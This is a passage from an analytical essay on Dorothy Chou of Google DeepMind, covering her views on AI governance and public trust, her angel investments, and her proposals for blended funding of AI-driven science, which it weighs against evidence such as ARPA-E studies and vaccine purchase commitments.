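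Chou argued that the people who build a new technology are often the only ones who can forecast its effects. That is a good reason for them to warn governments and explain what they know, but it doesn't entitle them to a larger say in the rules than other citizens. A government that depends on a company's scientists for information may also struggle to tell a warning from lobbying.

### Does the case serve Google?

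The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Chou's position was plainly self-interested. In *Now gosh, yes, this does surprise, doesn't it?*, it mocked a Guardian article she had written as head of public affairs at Google DeepMind, portraying her as speaking for an incumbent worried about newcomers. It also complained that she wanted to regulate even the flow of money to innovators, but the passage it quoted doesn't ask for that. In that passage, Chou urges investors to reward responsible products and cites a venture capital firm that writes conditions on responsibility into its own contracts.

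The suspicion is more plausible for her views on release. In early 2023 OpenAI had a hugely popular chatbot and Google did not, so a norm against testing on the public would have slowed Google's rival. Long consultations are also easier for a laboratory of about 1,500 people, which already employed ethicists, than for a start-up. A warning against overly specific laws is also convenient for any company that would have to follow them.

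Other positions Chou took would put Google at some disadvantage. She asked for rules that apply across industries in addition to rules for each sector, wanted to pay outsiders to expose bias in AI products, and said she welcomed more competition. She also regretted the decline of unions, which an employee who was only defending the company would have had little reason to mention.

### Trust and the biotech comparison

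According to The Existential Hope Podcast's notes for her 2026 episode, Chou warns that AI companies are about to repeat a "public engagement mistake" that the biotech industry already made. Foresight Institute, in its summary, calls it a mistake about public trust and adds that the technology industry has never been good at talking to the public it builds for. Neither summary identifies the mistake.

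The most familiar candidate is genetically modified food in Europe. In 1996 American exporters began shipping modified soya there mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily tell which foods contained it. Opposition grew, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004.

Marris and colleagues held discussion groups in five countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001) and concluded that participants' doubts did not come mainly from ignorance of the science. Participants wanted to know who needed these products, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had given them a real choice. Better explanations alone would not have satisfied them, though AI companies could still conclude that the industry explained itself badly and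 that they need to communicate better.

Foresight's phrase about talking to the public fits the first lesson, and Chou's 2023 call for a public mandate fits the second. The podcast also has a chapter on why public imagination matters as much as public policy, but imagining futures has the same limit here as in the Model Machines exhibition.

Surveys suggest that people care about having some control over AI. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half wanted more control over AI's role in their own lives. Two years earlier, Christoff had told Chou that the public distrusts both companies and the government, which are supposed to manage the technology together.

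The comparison with biotech is weakest for chatbots, because people choose to use them and can see the benefit. Modified soya mainly helped farmers and seed companies. Even in the 1990s, some modified food did well when shoppers had a choice. Two British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, which was popular until the wider controversy over modified food. Chatbots are more like that purée than like the soya. The soya is a better comparison for software that screens job applications, since applicants often don't know an employer is using it and can't easily avoid it if they do.

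## How does Chou want money to steer AI and science?

Chou told Tech'ed Up in 2023 that she invests in start-ups because "markets are a huge way to shift normative behavior". She is an angel investor, someone who puts their own or allotted money into very young companies. She has since argued for a new way of funding science, in which governments, charities and private investors share the risk.

### The start-ups Chou has backed

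Chou works with Ada Ventures and Atomico, venture capital firms that pool money to buy shares in young companies. SXSW London describes her as a venture partner and angel investor with the two firms and says she supports "historically excluded founders" in undervalued markets. A venture partner is usually a part-time adviser who helps a firm find and judge companies. Ada Ventures invests at the earliest stages. According to On Purpose's *Ada Ventures*, its mission is to open venture capital to people with customers whom other venture-backed companies serve badly.

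Some of the money Chou invests may be Atomico's. The firm's angel programme gives each new angel $100,000 to invest in almost any founder they like, and shares the profits with them (Atomico, 2022). Atomico itself invests at a later stage, so the programme helps it get to know promising founders early.

No public record shows how much Chou has invested. PipeSeed, a database of start-up investors, lists eight companies as her investments and gives the total raised from all investors in each round.

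| Company | Business | Date | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| JusticeText | Video evidence software for public defenders | September 2022 | $2.2 million |
| Juniver | Support for people with eating disorders | March 2023 | $1.1 million |
| Odin | Tools for raising and investing venture capital | May 2023 | $3.0 million |
| Fertifa | Fertility care as an employee benefit | June 2023 | $6.3 million |
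| Finster AI | AI for financial research | December 2023 | $1.8 million |
| CuspAI | AI for designing materials | June 2024 | $30 million |
| Maiven | AI for complying with climate policy | March 2025 | $1.8 million |
| Automated Architecture | Small robotic factories for construction | June 2025 | $6.9 million |

The rounds total about $53 million, but an angel investor normally contributes only a small share. Two of the eight investments are better documented. JusticeText named Chou among its angels, and Silicon Canals reported that she and a DeepMind colleague, Mehdi Ghissassi, had backed CuspAI.

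JusticeText is a good example of what Chou says she looks for. Its two founders met as computer science students in Chicago and built software that transcribes police video, because public defenders were receiving more footage than they could watch. A legal non-profit in Tulsa used the transcripts to get a murder charge dismissed in a case with about 20 hours of body-camera footage. Fertifa also fits, since Chou discussed women's health in EUVC's *Angel investing insights with Dorothy Chou*.

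CuspAI is harder to reconcile with the aim, because people with its founders' backgrounds rarely struggle to meet investors. One founder, Max Welling, is a well-known AI professor and a former vice president at Qualcomm, and the other had worked at Google and BASF.

Atomico has published figures on its angels as a group, but there are none for Chou's own portfolio. In 2021, 64 percent of the new angels' investments went to teams with at least one underrepresented founder. Atomico (2021) also reported that 57 percent of its angels from underrepresented backgrounds had put most of their investments into underrepresented founders, compared with 20 percent of the angels it surveyed elsewhere in Europe. But this compares a selected part of Atomico's group with angels of every background, so it is weak evidence on whether the programme changed anyone's choices.

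### Conditions in the contract

Chou told Tech'ed Up that venture capitalists, executives and boards have a much faster effect than governments on how AI enters society. This was the "markets" part of the scheme she took from Lessig. As an example, she said Atomico writes environmental, social and diversity requirements into its term sheets when it leads an investment.

A term sheet sets out the price and main conditions of a deal before lawyers draft the full contract. The lead investor negotiates it and the other investors usually accept its terms, so one firm's condition can apply to the whole funding round. Such a condition might require a start-up to adopt a hiring policy within six months, or to report to its board on how it tests its models.

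Investors have the most leverage before they sign, but a founder with several offers can still take the one with the fewest conditions. After signing, an investor who sues over a broken promise damages a company it partly owns. Small investors have even less leverage, and PipeSeed lists no funding round that Chou led.

Chou named no company that had changed because of such a condition. The better evidence on investor pressure comes from large companies. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, studied one large investor's requests to 613 listed American companies on environmental, social and governance matters. About 18 percent of the requests succeeded. A start-up needs the money more than a listed company does and might agree more readily, but it might also sign a policy and then not act on it.

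Investors can also push the other way. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit, which had a duty to the organisation's mission and not to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Chou was right that boards and investors can act fast, but her argument only works if they want what the public wants. Regulators can also act fast when they have a law to enforce, as Italy's did when it halted ChatGPT in spring 2023.

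Executives who invest on the side create another problem, because they may know their employer's unannounced plans or be able to steer a partnership towards a company they own shares in. Google seems comfortable with the practice. Fortune (2025) reported that Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind and Google Research, had backed 37 AI start-ups in two years.

Chou's investments clearly overlap with her other roles. DeepMind researches new materials, which is also CuspAI's business. Finster AI's founder is a former DeepMind researcher, according to FinTech Global's *Finster AI raises $15m to transform financial intelligence*. Chou also now chairs UCLPartners, so a health company in her portfolio could one day want its help in reaching NHS patients. There is no sign that she has misused any of these positions. A published list of her holdings, and a rule that she steps aside from decisions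 affecting them, would address most of the concern.

### Who should carry which risk?

Chou set out her plan for science with Zoë Brammer, DeepMind's strategic foresight manager, in *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, from Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit that designs funds for scientific research. They argue that a company built on new science often needs $5 million to $10 million just to show that its idea works, and that no single source of money suits that stage. Venture capitalists want returns sooner, and government grants often stop where commercial work begins.

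They propose blended finance, which combines grants, public money and private investment so that each bears the risk it can best carry. One of their examples is Longeveron, a cell therapy company that raised about $26 million from private investors in its first five years and around $20 million in US government health grants.

Chou divided up the work more precisely in *Funding the Future of Science*, an interview with Tom Kalil published by Renaissance Philanthropy, which he runs. She said governments should pay for shared datasets, infrastructure and training, which benefit everyone but can't fully repay any single investor. Philanthropists can move faster and tolerate more uncertainty, so they should fund work that is too applied for a research grant but too uncertain for venture capital, such as laboratories that check AI predictions. Venture capitalists should invest once the scientific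 question is reasonably clear and the company mainly has to carry out its plan.

Some projects fall between these categories. A drug for a neglected tropical disease, for example, may have too small a market for venture capital but be too close to a product for a research grant. For such projects, Chou suggested recoverable grants, which recipients typically repay only if the project succeeds, and loans repaid from revenue.

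The weak point of Chou's scheme is the government's share of the funding. She overstated the problem when she said public funders had "largely abdicated" their role, since the US National Institutes of Health alone still has a budget of more than $40 billion a year. But if governments do cut back, philanthropists have far too little money to replace them, and the later investors in her scheme would have less to build on.

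### The AlphaFold recipe

Chou holds up AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as the example to follow. When Kalil asked her whether its success was luck, she replied that it depended on three conditions that other fields could create on purpose.

One was a clear measure of success. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has asked teams to predict the structures of proteins from their sequences, using proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers compare the predictions with the real structures, so everybody can see who is making progress.

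Another was decades of open data. Scientists have deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971 for one another's use, without machine learning in mind. The last was a research culture in which people were comfortable with long projects and worked freely across disciplines.

It is a good account of AlphaFold, but the conditions are harder to reproduce than Chou implies. She and Brammer call for a "PDB for genomics", for example, yet geneticists have had a public archive of DNA sequences, GenBank, since 1982. For many questions, they lack an agreed right answer. A laboratory can usually measure a protein's shape, but a gene's effect on someone's health depends on their other genes, their diet and much else.

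Long-term research also costs money. DeepMind could spend years on protein folding because Google was covering its losses, and few university laboratories or start-ups have a backer like that.

### From a prediction to a result

In the Existential Hope podcast, Chou said it was not "rational or logical" that investment in biotech had fallen after AlphaFold's Nobel Prize. But the costs she described in her interview with Kalil suggest the fall might have been rational. An AI model can predict which molecule might treat a disease, but somebody then has to make and test it, in experiments that Chou said can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Clinical trials cost far more, and most drugs that enter them fail. AlphaFold made an early step much cheaper, but the later steps are still expensive, so an investor could admire it and still decide not to invest in biotech.

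DeepMind has encountered this gap in its own work. In 2023 it announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Chou wants experimental scientists involved before predictions are made, and funders who will pay for testing without requiring each experiment to be justified in advance. She said that universities and parts of the AI industry reward people for staying in simulation, where the results look clean. She also proposed a shared database of negative results that would record the conditions that failed as well as the outcome. This may be her most useful suggestion, because a model trained only on successes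 has little chance to learn what doesn't work. But companies would need a reason to contribute, since competitors could use the data to avoid repeating their failures.

### What Google.org has funded

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has run two programmes along these lines. *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science* (Johnson, 2024) announced the AI for Science fund in November 2024. *Google.org Names 12 Awardees For $20 Million AI For Science Fund* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the twelve recipients include universities, non-profits and start-ups. They work on health, agriculture and biodiversity, and also share $2 million in credit for Google's cloud services, according to TechFinitive's *Google names winners of $20 million funding for AI science projects*.

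The larger programme, the Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Science, opened in February 2026 with $30 million and has DeepMind and Renaissance Philanthropy as partners. Applicants could ask for between $500,000 and $3 million, plus cloud credit and six months of technical support, according to ESG News' *Google Launches $30M AI for Science Initiative*. In October, Google.org awarded $36 million, more than it had promised, to 17 organisations (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*), an average of about $2.1 million each.

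The University of Cape Town received $1.6 million to study how genetic differences affect the way African patients process medicines, so that doctors can choose safer drugs and doses. More than 3,000 applicants competed, according to ITWeb's *UCT gets R26m Google grant for AI drug research* (2026). Severson (2026) reported in *In Brief* that a team at the University of Texas at Austin will use its award for fusion research over three years.

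Chou spoke for the strategy behind the challenge, but there is no record of her choosing recipients, and she had become an adviser to DeepMind before the awards. The Cape Town project fits her description of philanthropy's role because it serves patients whom drug research has neglected. So far both programmes consist of grants, and they will test blended finance only if governments or investors later put money into the same projects. Chou told Kalil that the challenge should also publish cases where predictions failed to become results, which would be useful to other funders whether or not investors follow.

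### Do the precedents support the plan?

Chou and Brammer's main example of public money drawing in private money is ARPA-E, the US agency that funds risky energy research. They write that it has invested about $2.9 billion in over 475 projects, which attracted more than $7.6 billion from private investors. That is about $2.60 of private money for each public dollar. The project count looks out of date, because ARPA-E was already reporting more than 475 projects in 2016, when it had spent about $1.3 billion.

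That ratio does not show that the grants caused the investment. ARPA-E tries to pick the most promising projects, and so do investors. If investors would have put $6 billion into the same projects anyway, the grants would have brought in only $1.6 billion, or about 55 cents per public dollar. A few very successful companies could also account for much of the total.

Better evidence comes from comparing companies that got grants with similar ones that did not. In 2020, Anna Goldstein and colleagues made this comparison for 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The start-ups patented more than comparable clean-energy companies but had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, surviving or being sold. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied a different Energy Department programme, comparing firms ranked just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. An early grant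 of up to $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, while the larger grants that followed had little effect. Howell's result supports Chou's view that public money matters most at the start much better than the ARPA-E ratio does.

The essay also recommends advance market commitments, in which funders promise to buy a product before companies have made it or built enough factories for it. The best known began in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies received a higher price for their early doses and in return agreed to sell later ones for no more than $3.50 each.

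Chou and Brammer say this sped up distribution by five years and saved an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. Both figures match a 2020 review by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. The five years come from a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which spread more slowly in the same countries without such a commitment. The 700,000 figure is an estimate of the lives saved by the vaccines, some of which would have reached children without the commitment. The essay also says the commitment cut prices "for everyone", but the price cap applied only to the poor countries in the scheme. The commitment did little to start the research, since the first two vaccines were already close to approval. It is therefore a good precedent for mass-producing a nearly finished product, but a weaker one for the early science that Chou most wants to fund.

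Their Covid-19 figures are broadly right too. Several vaccines were ready within a year, and people received billions of doses in 2021. But purchase commitments direct a product to whoever makes them, and rich countries had bought most of the early supply. As a result, COVAX, the scheme meant to supply poorer countries, delivered fewer than one billion doses that year, about half its original goal.

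### Public data and private profit

A reader of the essay commented that the Protein Data Bank was a public project while DeepMind belongs to Google, so the gains "compound at the private layer". On this view, taxpayers pay for the risky part of science and companies keep the rewards.

AlphaFold 2 is a poor example of that. DeepMind published the model's code in 2021 and by early 2022 had also allowed commercial use of the trained model. Anyone can use its database of predicted structures for any purpose if they give credit.

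AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA, fits the objection much better. When DeepMind announced it in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website that limited daily use and banned commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. That November, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the trained model. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent as DeepMind, could use AlphaFold 3 commercially. Its agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis could bring in nearly $3 billion if the research succeeds.

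But an open archive that lets one company profit also lets others compete with that company. Researchers at MIT trained Boltz-1, a system similar to DeepMind's, largely on the same public archive and released it in late 2024 for anyone to use, including companies.

Chou and Brammer propose permissive licensing, which would let entrepreneurs build freely on publicly funded data and tools. This helps start-ups, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection. The Protein Data Bank's licence was already about as permissive as possible, which is why DeepMind could train AlphaFold 3 on its data and restrict the result. The recipients of Google.org's first fund have accepted a stricter standard. DevStyler reports that all of them are committed to open science and that Google.org expects their projects to produce open datasets and tools.

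The essay's proposal for a "PDB for materials science" could also benefit Chou's own investments. Open materials data could save money for CuspAI, which was worth more than $500 million after a funding round in September 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised it. The data would also help CuspAI's competitors, so the proposal does little to favour one company. Still, the note about Chou at the end of the essay gives only her DeepMind job, and it should have disclosed that she had invested in the field.

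In return, public funders could require companies that train models on a publicly funded archive to give academics free access, or to add some of their own data to the archive. Such conditions would put off some companies, and funders would struggle to check what data a private model was trained on. The reader suggested another arrangement, in which a public-interest body owns the resulting inventions and licenses them to a company that sells the product.
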